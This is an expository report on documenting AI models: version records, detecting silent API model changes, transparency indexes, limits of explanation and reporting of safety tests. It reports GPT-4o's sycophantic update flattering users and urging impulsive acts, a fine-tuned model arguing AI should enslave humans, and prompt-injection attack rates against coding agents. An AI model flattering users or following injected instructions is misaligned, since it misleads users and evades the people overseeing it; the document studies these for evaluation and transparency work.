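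The zero for matching a served model to its evaluation reflects a strict standard. Abraham and Bucknall wanted outsiders to have a way to check the model name in an API response, which the provider supplies. Under a looser standard, a customer could match an Opus 4.7 response to Anthropic's card by its identifier and trust Anthropic that the served model is the one the card describes.

Contracts may forbid customers from running their own tests. Six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking, outright or through clauses about competing products. Cohere, which earned the highest percentage of its available points, explicitly prohibits it. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a competing-products clause, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

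One person did all the scoring. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the companies independently, so it is unknown how often two scorers would have disagreed. The scorecard covers only what companies disclose, so a provider would get no credit for excellent private records, and the scores do not measure how often models change without announcement.

### Two cases from April 2025

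On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began moving ChatGPT users to an updated GPT-4o, and it finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see the problem. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In less than a week, "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT had meant the old weights, the new weights, the new weights with a different system prompt, and the old weights again. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

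Before OpenAI released the update, automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and the company relied on the favourable results. It later suspected that one cause of the sycophancy was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

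OpenAI did not proactively announce the GPT-4o update because it expected the change to be subtle, and it admitted that its release notes had too little detail. It had already released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in under a year. With a proper version record, anyone who noticed a change in tone that weekend could have connected it to an update, though the record would not have revealed the sycophancy in advance. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

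In the other case, Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April, and its *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that people could not download. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena complained that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the experimental model gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The released model ranked 32nd on 12 April, although the gaps between models were small.

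In Meta's defence, it had put "Experimental" in the variant's name, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the site did not specifically forbid customised versions. But *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of the site's data, found that Meta had tried 27 private models there in March alone. Even if all 27 had been equally good, the highest score would probably have overstated that model's quality because of luck in the voting.

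The April 2026 rules in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, from Arena (formerly LMArena), require a company that wants a score listed before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two differ, but still lets companies test several variants anonymously. Anyone can download an open-weights model and check it, which is how Arena could test the released Maverick. For a closed model, Arena has little more than the company's confirmation to rely on.

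### Which changes should reopen the document

EU law requires providers to keep several of their documents current, but terms such as "substantial modification" leave much of the decision about what counts to the provider. Abraham and Bucknall would replace them with three triggers:

- A *capability trigger* applies when benchmark scores or refusals shift by more than a set amount, or when a new dangerous capability appears. The provider must then repeat the full evaluation.
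- A *drift trigger* applies when answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move by more than a set amount. The provider must update its documentation.
- A *component trigger* applies when the provider changes a part such as the system prompt, a filter, a tool or the routing. The provider must log the change publicly within a fixed time.

They leave the exact thresholds to regulators. They also propose legal protection for people who benchmark models in good faith, since triggers are of limited use if outsiders are not allowed to check whether one has been reached.

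In the GPT-4o episode, the component trigger would have covered OpenAI's Sunday-night change to the system prompt but not the update itself, because new weights are not on the list of components. The capability trigger might also have missed the update, which did well in OpenAI's own evaluations. The drift trigger could have caught it if some of the fixed prompts gave the model a chance to flatter. Adding the weights to the list of components would be a simple improvement. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that a provider could also keep the model's answers to the fixed prompts steady while its other behaviour drifts. They suggest rotating the prompts or giving outside testers a private set.

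### Detecting a change from outside

Customers can monitor an API for model changes themselves, without waiting for an announcement. Chauvin and colleagues developed a very cheap way to do this, using the probabilities behind a model's text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, first assigning a probability to every token it could write. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest few probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and look only at these log probabilities.

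The values fluctuate even when nothing has changed, because servers process requests in batches and spread them over different machines. The method therefore compares averages:

1. Collect *N* responses in each of two periods.
2. For each of the *n* tokens that appear in any response, average its log probability within each period, giving *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ. If a response lacks a token, use the lowest value in that response.
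3. Compute the mean absolute difference, *S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|.
4. Shuffle all 2*N* responses into two random groups, recompute *S*, and repeat many times. If only a small share of the shuffles, say under 5%, give a value at least as large as the real one, conclude that something has changed.

To test the method, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered copies of each of five small open models. The method scored 0.915 at telling altered copies from originals, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Repeating 100 algebra questions scored 0.878, and a statistical comparison of the models' text scored 0.670. The method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning but had more trouble with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for the algebra questions.

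They then monitored 189 API endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. To avoid false alarms, they used a stricter rule, flagging a change only when *S* exceeded 1 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on endpoints for open-weight models, and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius would not give details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

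The 37 cases are not necessarily all retrained models, because new hardware or serving software can also shift the probabilities. In one case, probably only the tokenizer, which converts text to tokens and back, had changed. The method also needs an API that returns log probabilities, and only 23% of reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. A dishonest provider could learn to recognise the query and return stored values, though inconsistent results from other queries could expose it.

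### Finding out which model it is

Log-probability tracking compares an endpoint's current log-probabilities with its earlier ones, so it can't detect that a provider has served the wrong model from the first day. To check a model's identity from its answers, the tester needs to compare them with those of a trusted copy of the claimed model.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send 100 ordinary prompts to the API once each and to their own copy of the model 100 times each. They score each answer by how highly the local copy ranks its tokens as likely next tokens. For each prompt, they find where the API's score falls among the 100 local scores. If the two models are the same, the API's score is equally likely to fall at any position, so the positions should be spread evenly across the 100 prompts. The standard Cramér–von Mises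 test measures how far they depart from an even spread. Because the prompts look like normal traffic and go to the API only once, a cheating provider would find it hard to single them out.

Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that used a different model for anywhere from none to all of the requests, and averaged the detection rate over that range. The average was about 0.86 to 0.90 for hidden system prompts designed to break a model's safety training, and 0.39 to 0.64 for 4-bit copies. For 8-bit copies it was only 0.05 to 0.13, little better than the test's 5% false-alarm rate.

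An honest provider may also run the model with different settings from the tester's copy, such as another temperature (which controls how random the answers are), a penalty on repetition, or a default system prompt. *API-TAIL*, by Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) at TokenRhythm Technologies, allows for these differences. They score each answer by how much more improbable it is under the claimed model than a typical answer from that model, in standard deviations. They then choose the temperature at which the scores roughly balance out over the whole batch, which absorbs most differences in settings. Finally, they count the answers that still score above 3 and raise an alarm if there are more than an honest provider would plausibly produce under any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

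With 200 requests, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints, and below 1% on most. A customer who ran the test weekly on the endpoint with the highest rate would get three or four false alarms a year. When the researchers replaced 10% of the answers with those of another model, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It was weakest against the previous release of the same model. When answers were long, it detected one deployment of that release at most 7% of the time, even when that deployment supplied a quarter of the answers. This weakness matters because customers would get an older release if a provider quietly rolled back an update.

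Mei and colleagues also adapted Zhu's test to the same range of honest settings, and it then failed to detect any 10% substitution. Although they developed a rival method, their comparison shows how much sensitivity a test can lose when it has to tolerate ordinary variation.

An alarm from either test doesn't prove fraud. API-TAIL flagged one endpoint in 79% to 99% of audits, and that provider openly documents that it adds its own system prompt. Nor does a pass prove that an endpoint runs the original model, since most 8-bit copies would pass Zhu's test. The hospital can't use either test because its provider keeps the weights secret.

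Cryptography could prove that a particular model produced an answer. Chauvin and colleagues mention zkLLM, which takes minutes to generate a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, far too slow for a busy service. TOPLOC, which is based on a form of hashing, needs much less computation. Both require the provider's cooperation.

### Whether a drop in the pass rate is real

What the hospital can do is test the tool's behaviour. Suppose staff checked 500 summaries when they adopted a snapshot, and 92% passed. After an update they check 500 summaries of other patients' notes, and 89% pass. The overall pass rate is 90.5%, so the standard error of the difference is

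√(0.905 × 0.095 × (1/500 + 1/500)) ≈ 0.0185,

and *z* = 0.03 / 0.0185 ≈ 1.6. The usual threshold is 1.96. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten.

That doesn't mean the update was harmless. The 95% confidence interval runs from an improvement of 0.6 points to a decline of 6.6. If the true drop is three points, a comparison of this size will detect it only about 37% of the time. For an 80% chance, the hospital would need

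*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.92 × 0.08 + 0.89 × 0.11) / 0.03² ≈ 1,500

summaries for each version. At that rate, checking by hand after every update would be a serious burden.

Running both versions on the same notes can reduce the number of notes needed. Some notes are harder than others for any model, and a paired comparison largely cancels out this variation. Only the notes on which the versions disagree provide evidence about which is better. Suppose that, of 500 notes, the old version alone passes on 25 and the new version alone on 10, with overall pass rates again at 92% and 89%. Then *z* = (25 − 10) / √(25 + 10) ≈ 2.5, which is strong evidence of a decline. If the two versions' failures were unrelated, the split would be about 50 and 35, *z* would again be 1.6, and pairing would not help.

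For a paired test, the hospital needs the old version's answers, and it should store them because the provider may withdraw the old snapshot once the notice period ends. It should also run the old version twice on some of the notes, since a language model can pass on one attempt and fail on the next even when it hasn't been updated.

### A version record

All this is easier if somebody has recorded what was running and when. The template below adapts questions from Abraham and Bucknall's scorecard to the two examples, again with invented details.

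| Field | Lender's default model | Hospital's summary tool |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Model 3.1; production software may not use "latest" | Provider's pinned identifier, never an alias |
| Hash | SHA-256 of the model file and of the code that prepares its inputs | SHA-256 of the hospital's prompt and filter files; none available for the provider's weights |
| Host and precision | Lender's own server; full precision | Provider's API; precision not disclosed |
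| Surrounding parts | Refusal threshold of 20%; explanation script version 2 | Prompt 12, filter 4, record links, temperature setting |
| Tests of this version | 40,000 held-out loans, run on the file with this hash | 400 summaries with stored outputs; the provider's system card and the snapshot it identifies, if any |
| Dates | In service since 3 March | In service since 10 May; provider's announced retirement date |
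| Changes | Date, part changed, reason, tests repeated | The same, plus unannounced changes that staff detect |
| Responsible person | Head of credit models | Clinical safety officer |

Where a provider won't supply something, staff should write "not disclosed" instead of leaving a blank.

Hashes give the lender a complete chain of custody for its own model. The hospital's provider could take a first step towards the same by publishing a hash of the tested weights in its system card. This would commit the provider to one exact file, and an auditor with access to the servers could check whether that file is the one in use. Publishing the hash would not reveal the weights, since nobody can reconstruct a file from its hash.

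*Hardware attestation* could extend that check to customers. A processor with a protected area hashes the software and weights it loads, then signs the result with a key certified by the chip's maker. The hospital's software could verify the signature and compare the hash with the one in the system card before sending any patient notes. The hospital would then rely on the chip's maker and the security of the protected area, instead of the provider's word, to know which weights were loaded. The signature would cover only what the processor had hashed, so a router or filter on another machine could still change without the hospital knowing.

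## Describing architecture and training, and what that leaves unexplained

The hospital could use a matching hash to confirm that its provider has loaded the right file, but it would need a description of the model's architecture and training to know what kind of model the file contains. The EU's Model Documentation Form covers most of the items below. Readers can use each item to predict something, but seldom what the model will do with a particular input.

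| Item in the record | What a reader can predict from it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Layers and parameters | Memory use, speed and cost | Accuracy on the reader's own task |
| Input types | Whether the model accepts scans or audio | How well it interprets them |
| Context length | The longest text it can take in at once | Whether it makes use of all of that text |
| Data sources and languages | Subjects and languages in which it is likely to be weak | What it actually learned from them |
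| Knowledge cutoff (date of the newest training data) | Events it can't know about without a search tool | How much it knows about earlier events |
| Training compute | Energy use, and whether some laws apply | Which abilities the computation produced |
| Fine-tuning stages | The behaviour the developer was aiming for | Side effects |

The predictions about memory and computation are the most reliable, because they are mostly arithmetic. A language model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 GB of memory to store them at two bytes each, or 35 GB at 4 bits each. As it processes text, it also stores numbers for every token. If it has 80 layers and stores 2,048 two-byte numbers in each, that is about 0.33 MB per token, so a patient record of 100,000 tokens needs another 33 GB. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, so their computation depends on that smaller number, but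 their memory use still depends on the total.

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of training text. If the developer trained this model on 15 trillion tokens, the total is

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

about a sixteenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Two disclosed numbers are enough for an outsider to make this estimate.

The lender can do a similar calculation. An ensemble of 300 trees, each with at most 64 end points, has at most 19,200 end points in total, so it will run quickly on an ordinary server. But the lender can't work out from this which applicants the ensemble will refuse, just as the hospital can't work out from the 33 GB figure whether a summary will leave out an allergy.

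### How much developers disclose

The most detailed survey of disclosure is an annual index of companies that build *foundation models*, another name for general-purpose models. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model and its release; and 36 cover its use afterwards. Seven companies reported on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public sources with some help from an AI agent. Two people scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then correct or add to their disclosures, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

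The mean score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. Companies were weakest on the size and make-up of their training data, where they earned 15% of the available points on average. They earned 25% for data on how people use their models, 26% for computing power, 29% for the models' impact and 31% for how they had acquired their data. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned nothing for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell how much of a good test score comes from memorization.

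The mean score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, but this does not reliably measure a decline in openness. Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones, often with stricter standards. They also added four companies, which averaged 21.5 points. Without those four, the 2025 mean would have been about 49. The actions of particular companies are better evidence of a decline. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. The third edition was still the latest in October 2026, when the Brazilian magazine Exame covered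 it in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos*.

Publishing a model's weights doesn't guarantee openness about anything else. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all release weights, but they scored 32, 31 and 26. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Developers rarely release training code, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), which summarises Stanford's broader AI Index. Without the data and code, outsiders can run a model but can't repeat its training to find out where a behaviour came from.

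The AI Transparency Atlas, by Mamirov and colleagues, gives a rather different ranking. They read 100 model cards on Hugging Face and found 947 different section titles, including 97 for the section on usage. They also built an automatic scorer and ran it on 50 models for under $3. The scorer searches the web for public documents, and three language models then vote on whether each topic is detailed, mentioned or absent. Safety tests, severe risks and mitigations carry 49% of the weight. The 50 models lost the most points for missing information on deception, 148 of a possible 200. They also lost 124 of 200 on hallucinations (invented facts) and 116 of 200 on child safety.

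xAI, joint last in the Index, scored about 80% in the Atlas, among the best. The different weights can't be the whole reason, because xAI also got zero in the Index for risks and for mitigations. But the Index assessed Grok 3, whereas Mamirov and colleagues also reviewed the document for the later Grok 4.1, which deals mainly with refusals, attacks and dangerous uses. Human scorers may also have been stricter than language models. A buyer would do better to look up the few items that matter for a decision than to rely on either total.

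### Why companies withhold information

Copyright is probably the strongest reason companies don't disclose their training data. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, and a published list of sources could help future claimants. Companies may also see their computing power as a competitive advantage, and a published risk assessment could be used against them in court. Other companies cite security. Among the companies that declined to take part in the Index, one said it didn't consider itself an AI developer, another said this kind of transparency didn't suit a business with corporate customers, and a third said its staff were too busy.

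Some of these reasons are weak. The three highest-scoring companies in the Index all sell mainly to corporate customers. Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason to withhold other items, disclose how they protect their weights from theft. A company bound by a confidential contract could usually still earn the point by explaining the restriction.

Wan and colleagues conclude from the wide range of scores that transparency depends mostly on how much a company values it. IBM, for example, earned all 34 points for data, computing and other resources. However, IBM put the total cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite model at $10 million. A company that has spent far more on a leading model has more to lose by revealing its methods, so IBM's example doesn't show that such a company could be equally open without hurting its business.

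The argument about staff time is easier to test. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, assessed five of the public training-data summaries that the AI Act requires. Four passed, including those from Hugging Face and the Swiss AI project, while Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. As of March 2026, they had found no summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI. If small open-source teams can write a summary, a large company can spare the staff to do it, though it may still fear lawsuits.

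### Generating a card automatically

Software can write parts of a model card. NVIDIA offers a toolkit that reads a model's repository (the folder of code, settings and documents its developers publish), retrieves the passages relevant to each field of the card, and has a language model fill in the field. It takes about a minute. In NVIDIA's test on public repositories, the toolkit filled in 91% of the fields, and 76% of those were correct.

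NVIDIA then deleted every PDF, text and Markdown file from the repositories and ran the toolkit on what remained, mainly code and settings. The toolkit filled in 61% of the fields, and accuracy fell to 28%. The two accuracy figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first covers completed fields and the second covers "verifiable" ones. If the second test counts blanks as errors, the completed fields may have been right more than 28% of the time. Still, the drop is large enough that many of them were probably wrong, although NVIDIA says the toolkit leaves a field blank rather than guess.

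The result makes sense because a settings file usually gives the number of layers and the context length, but rarely the origin of the training data or the uses the developers want to rule out. The toolkit can report those only if somebody has already written them down. NVIDIA also scored each field against the repository's own documentation, so a card that copied a developer's mistake would count as correct. The toolkit can save the lender's staff some typing, and its blanks can show them what they haven't documented, but they will have to supply the reasons for their choices themselves.

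### What the weights don't tell a reader

If a developer discloses everything, including the weights, anyone with enough hardware can run the model, but each run shows its behaviour on only one input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts. Reading the weights is no easier, since they are billions of numbers with no labels to show which ones make the model refuse or flatter.

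A description of the training can also mislead. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a programming request with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw. When they asked the model about unrelated subjects, it sometimes gave dangerous advice or argued that AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The effect was weaker in most of the open models they tried.

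In a second version of the training data, the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. The assistant's code was the same, but the model trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. A record that listed the architecture, the parameter count and "6,000 examples of insecure code" would fit both fine-tuned models. It would give a reader little reason to expect bad advice from either, so the developer would have had to test for it.

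An alternative to testing is to prove that a network never does a particular thing. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) addresses this problem for networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Each unit is either on or off, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. The paper proves that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. A violation is quick to confirm once somebody has found an input that causes it, but no known method is guaranteed to find such an input, or rule one out, in reasonable time for every network.

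This is a statement about the worst case, and Katz and colleagues did prove several properties of networks with 300 ReLUs each, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. Language models are vastly larger. Nobody has a formula for the hospital's requirement, "never leaves out an important allergy", either, whereas "turn left if an aircraft approaches from the right" can be written as inequalities between numbers.

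Explaining a single decision can be just as hard. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares decision trees, linear models and neural networks with yes-or-no inputs. One task is to find the smallest number of inputs that would have to change to reverse a decision, which is close to what a refused applicant wants to know. A computer can always do this quickly for a single decision tree or a linear model, but for neural networks the problem is NP-complete. The gap between trees and networks is smaller when the task is to find the smallest set of inputs that is enough to fix the decision, whatever the others are. That problem is NP-complete for a decision tree and probably harder still for a network.

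These results describe how the work grows as models get larger. With ten yes-or-no inputs, a computer can simply try all 1,024 combinations.

### How many models a short account can describe

A short account may not exist, even with unlimited computing time to look for one. Suppose the lender's model uses only ten yes-or-no facts about an applicant. The model must accept or refuse each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible applicants, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸, possible models.

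Now suppose that an account of the model may be at most 100 bits long, about a dozen characters of plain text. The number of different accounts is

2⁰ + 2¹ + … + 2¹⁰⁰ = 2¹⁰¹ − 1.

Each account can exactly describe at most one model, so fewer than one model in 2⁹²³ has an exact account this short. A better language for writing explanations would change which models have short accounts, but not how many. Rao (2025) builds a general theory on this counting argument in *The Limits of AI Explainability*.

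Allowing approximate accounts doesn't help much if the model is chosen at random from all 2¹⁰²⁴ possibilities. The chance that one fixed account agrees with a random model on at least three-quarters of applicants is at most e⁻¹²⁸, or about 2⁻¹⁸⁵. Multiplying by the number of 100-bit accounts limits the chance that any of them is this accurate to about 2⁻⁸⁴, which is fewer than one model in 10²⁵. Rao states a similar result for accounts almost as long as the full list of decisions, but the proof works only up to about 18% of that length. For ten inputs that is 184 bits, so the proof covers 100-bit accounts.

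The counting argument can't show that any particular trained network lacks a short description, because lenders don't pick models at random. Training selects for patterns that carry over to new cases, and a random function has none. A model that predicts well for borrowers outside its training data must have captured some regularity, which may have a short description. For example, "Refuse anyone with two missed payments" completely describes one of the 2¹⁰²⁴ models. With only ten inputs, even the full list of 1,024 decisions would fit on a page, but with thirty inputs it would have over a billion entries.

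Two limits remain despite this reply. No method can guarantee a short, exact account of every model, and some of what useful models learn cannot be compressed. If a language model can correctly give the standard doses of 5,000 drugs, an exact account of its behaviour has to contain those doses or some way to derive them. No short rule produces them all, so a one-page account of the model has to leave things out.

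### Two proposed impossibility proofs

Rao measures a model by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that reproduces its behaviour exactly. Rao defines an explanation as a simpler function that imitates the model. If the explanation's shortest program is shorter than the model's, the explanation must differ from the model on at least one input, because two functions that agree on every input have the same Kolmogorov complexity. Rao concludes that no regulation can achieve unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error all at once.

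The first step is sound, but the conclusion needs more than one differing input. The difference could be in the sixth decimal place if the model outputs a probability, or concern an applicant who will never exist if it answers yes or no. Rao's proof assumes that the error grows beyond any negligible level as models become more complex, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. No one can calculate the size of the gap for a given model either, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. The size of a model's file sets only a rough upper limit on its complexity.

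Rao also argues that the length of explanations of smooth functions grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The calculation divides each input's range into intervals and records one value for every combination, so ten intervals for each of ten inputs would give ten billion values. Some smooth functions may need this much detail, but the lender's logistic regression, which is also smooth, can be written as a one-line formula.

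*The Explainability Trilemma*, an article in the newsletter Burden of Proof, draws a more useful lesson from the theorem, which is that an explanation can disagree with the model on some inputs and still be accurate for every case that arises in practice. The lender can test this by comparing the two on recent applications. But the result holds only while applicants stay similar, so the lender would have to repeat the comparison after opening branches in a new region.

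Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a related result that also covers models with random outputs, such as language models. Unlike the known impossibility theorem for feature attributions, it doesn't depend on the type of explanation. Leaving out small terms, it is

The number of bits needed to encode the right answer using the model's probabilities, plus the length of an exact explanation, is at least the length of the shortest program that produces the right answer from the question.

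An exact explanation must let a computer work out the model's probability for every possible answer. The computer can use those probabilities to compress the right answer, and the better the model, the shorter the compressed version. Together, the explanation and the compressed answer form a program that produces the right answer, so they can't be shorter than the shortest such program. If the task is complex and the model performs well, the explanation has to be long. Suzuki and Wang add that people can't understand an explanation that is too long, and conclude that no explanation can be both understandable and completely faithful when the task is complex and the model is good.

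An explanation counts as "complete" only if it reproduces every probability to any desired precision, which the hospital would never ask for. Suzuki and Wang leave approximate explanations to future work. The inequality also sets the explanation's minimum length at only the difference between the other two terms. Doctors could word the same discharge summary in thousands of ways, and this variety lengthens the shortest program, but it also adds to the bits that even an ideal model needs, so the explanation has to supply only the remainder. Suzuki and Wang argue that the remainder isn't always small, but they accept that nobody can calculate the complexity of a real task. They present the claim that no short program can write good text as a hypothesis, based on how poorly text generators worked before large language models.

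They advise giving up on complete faithfulness and explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. Neither proof rules out a short, accurate answer to a narrow question, such as whether a missed payment changed one applicant's result.

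## Reporting test results and known vulnerabilities

Nobody can work out a language model's behaviour from its weights, so most of the information about behaviour in its documentation comes from tests. A reader who doesn't know the conditions of a test can easily apply its result to the wrong system.

A buyer reading Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 could easily attribute a hacking test result to the wrong model, because the two share weights. One test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in a browser's code into working attacks. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 earned 78% of the available marks, compared with 40% for the older Claude Opus 4.8. When Anthropic ran Fable 5's safeguards on 410 attempts, they flagged 407, after an average of 27 turns. On most interfaces, Opus 4.8 takes over a request once the safeguards flag it. A buyer who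 copied the 78% into a description of Fable 5 would therefore be reporting a level of capability that the public can't use.

### What a result has to include

At a minimum, the record should identify the model snapshot and include the test prompts, or a few examples of them. It should also include the system prompt, the tools the model could use, and which safeguards were on. Readers also need the number of test items, the number of runs per item, an error bar, the rule for counting an answer as a failure, and who ran the test.

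*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) turned most of this into a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests, with advice from experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It asks developers to explain which threat a test is relevant to, how they built and scored it, how they drew out the model's best performance, how people perform on the same questions, and how the result affected their judgement of the risk. Drawing out the model's best performance matters because a poorly set-up test could produce a falsely reassuring low score. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with this checklist. All three reports were weak on providing sample questions and the full list of test conditions.

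STREAM mostly concerns the test itself. *Audit Cards* (2025) is a checklist for the circumstances around the test, including who the evaluators were, how much access and time they had, what protected their independence, and who reviewed their work. Some evaluators have begun to write down their own rules on these points. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk before release, follows a standard called AEF-1 from the AI Evaluator Forum. It has also published reports separately from the developers it works with, so readers can compare its account with the developer's summary.

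Other schemes differ mainly in emphasis. The Canadian government advice from ISED, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, starts with the test's purpose and the use it is meant to inform. The *Evaluation Cards* (2026) framework connects a written report to data from individual runs and facts about the benchmark, with different displays for different readers.

### A table from the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card

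A table on *prompt injection* in the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card helps explain these checklists. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in something the model will read while working, such as an email or a web page. Anthropic used Shade, automated attack software from the security company Gray Swan, to attack models doing coding tasks, with 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Against Mythos 5 without extra safeguards, 0.45% of attempts succeeded, and 8 scenarios had at least one success. With the safeguards, 0.41% of attempts succeeded, but 11 scenarios had at least one success.

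| Item | What Anthropic provides with this table |
|---|---|
| Snapshot | The final one, according to a general statement near the start of the card |
| Prompts | No sample scenario or attack |
| Tools | "Coding environments", without a list |
| Reasoning setting | Yes, for every row |
| Safeguards | Results with and without them, but no description of what they are |
| Number of runs | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each |
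| Error bars | None, but a significance test for one comparison |
| Rule for counting a success | None for this test |
| Comparison | Three other Claude models, with a warning that one is not comparable |
| Who ran it | Anthropic, with an outside company's tool |
| Interpretation | Yes, including an admission that Mythos 5 did worse than Claude Mythos Preview |

This is better than most published tables. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold working attacks, but it could have described one scenario without including the attack.

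The missing error bars are a bigger problem. A success rate of 0.45% over 8,000 attempts is 36 successes. If the attempts were independent, the 95% interval would be about 0.3% to 0.6%, but they weren't. Independent attempts at that rate would have broken about 24 of the 40 scenarios (59%), and only 8 broke. Some scenarios are evidently much easier to attack than others, so it is safer to treat the scenario as the unit of analysis. The success rate by scenario is 20% (8 of 40), with a 95% interval of about 10% to 35%.

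The same reasoning explains the rise from 8 scenarios to 11. Anthropic notes that the added scenarios went from zero successes in 200 attempts to one, and its significance test gave a p-value of about 0.45. The table therefore provides no evidence that the safeguards made things worse, and very little evidence that they helped Mythos 5. For Opus 4.8 with extended reasoning, the same safeguards cut successful attempts from 7.03% to 2.09%.

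These percentages don't estimate how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. Shade had already attacked earlier models in the same 40 scenarios, and few real attackers get 200 attempts at a target they have already studied.

### Repeated attempts and zero failures

If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

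If each attempt has a *p* = 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes ten attempts has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. A hundred attempts raise that to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%, and five hundred to over 99%. A safeguard that stops 99 attacks in 100 may therefore be weak protection against someone who can keep trying for free.

For this reason, a report should give the success rate for several different numbers of attempts. Gray Swan did this on another prompt-injection test in the same card. After one attempt, the success rate was 0.1% for Mythos 5, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. After a hundred, it was 4.8%, 6.1% and 9.6%, respectively. Someone who saw only the first figure would think the three models were equally resistant.

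The formula overstates the danger when the attempts are not independent, as in the coding test, where most scenarios withstood all 200. It is still a reasonable starting point if nobody has measured the effect of repetition.

A related calculation applies when a test finds no failures at all. Suppose a system passes 1,000 independent trials. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of that happening is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives

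*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.3%.

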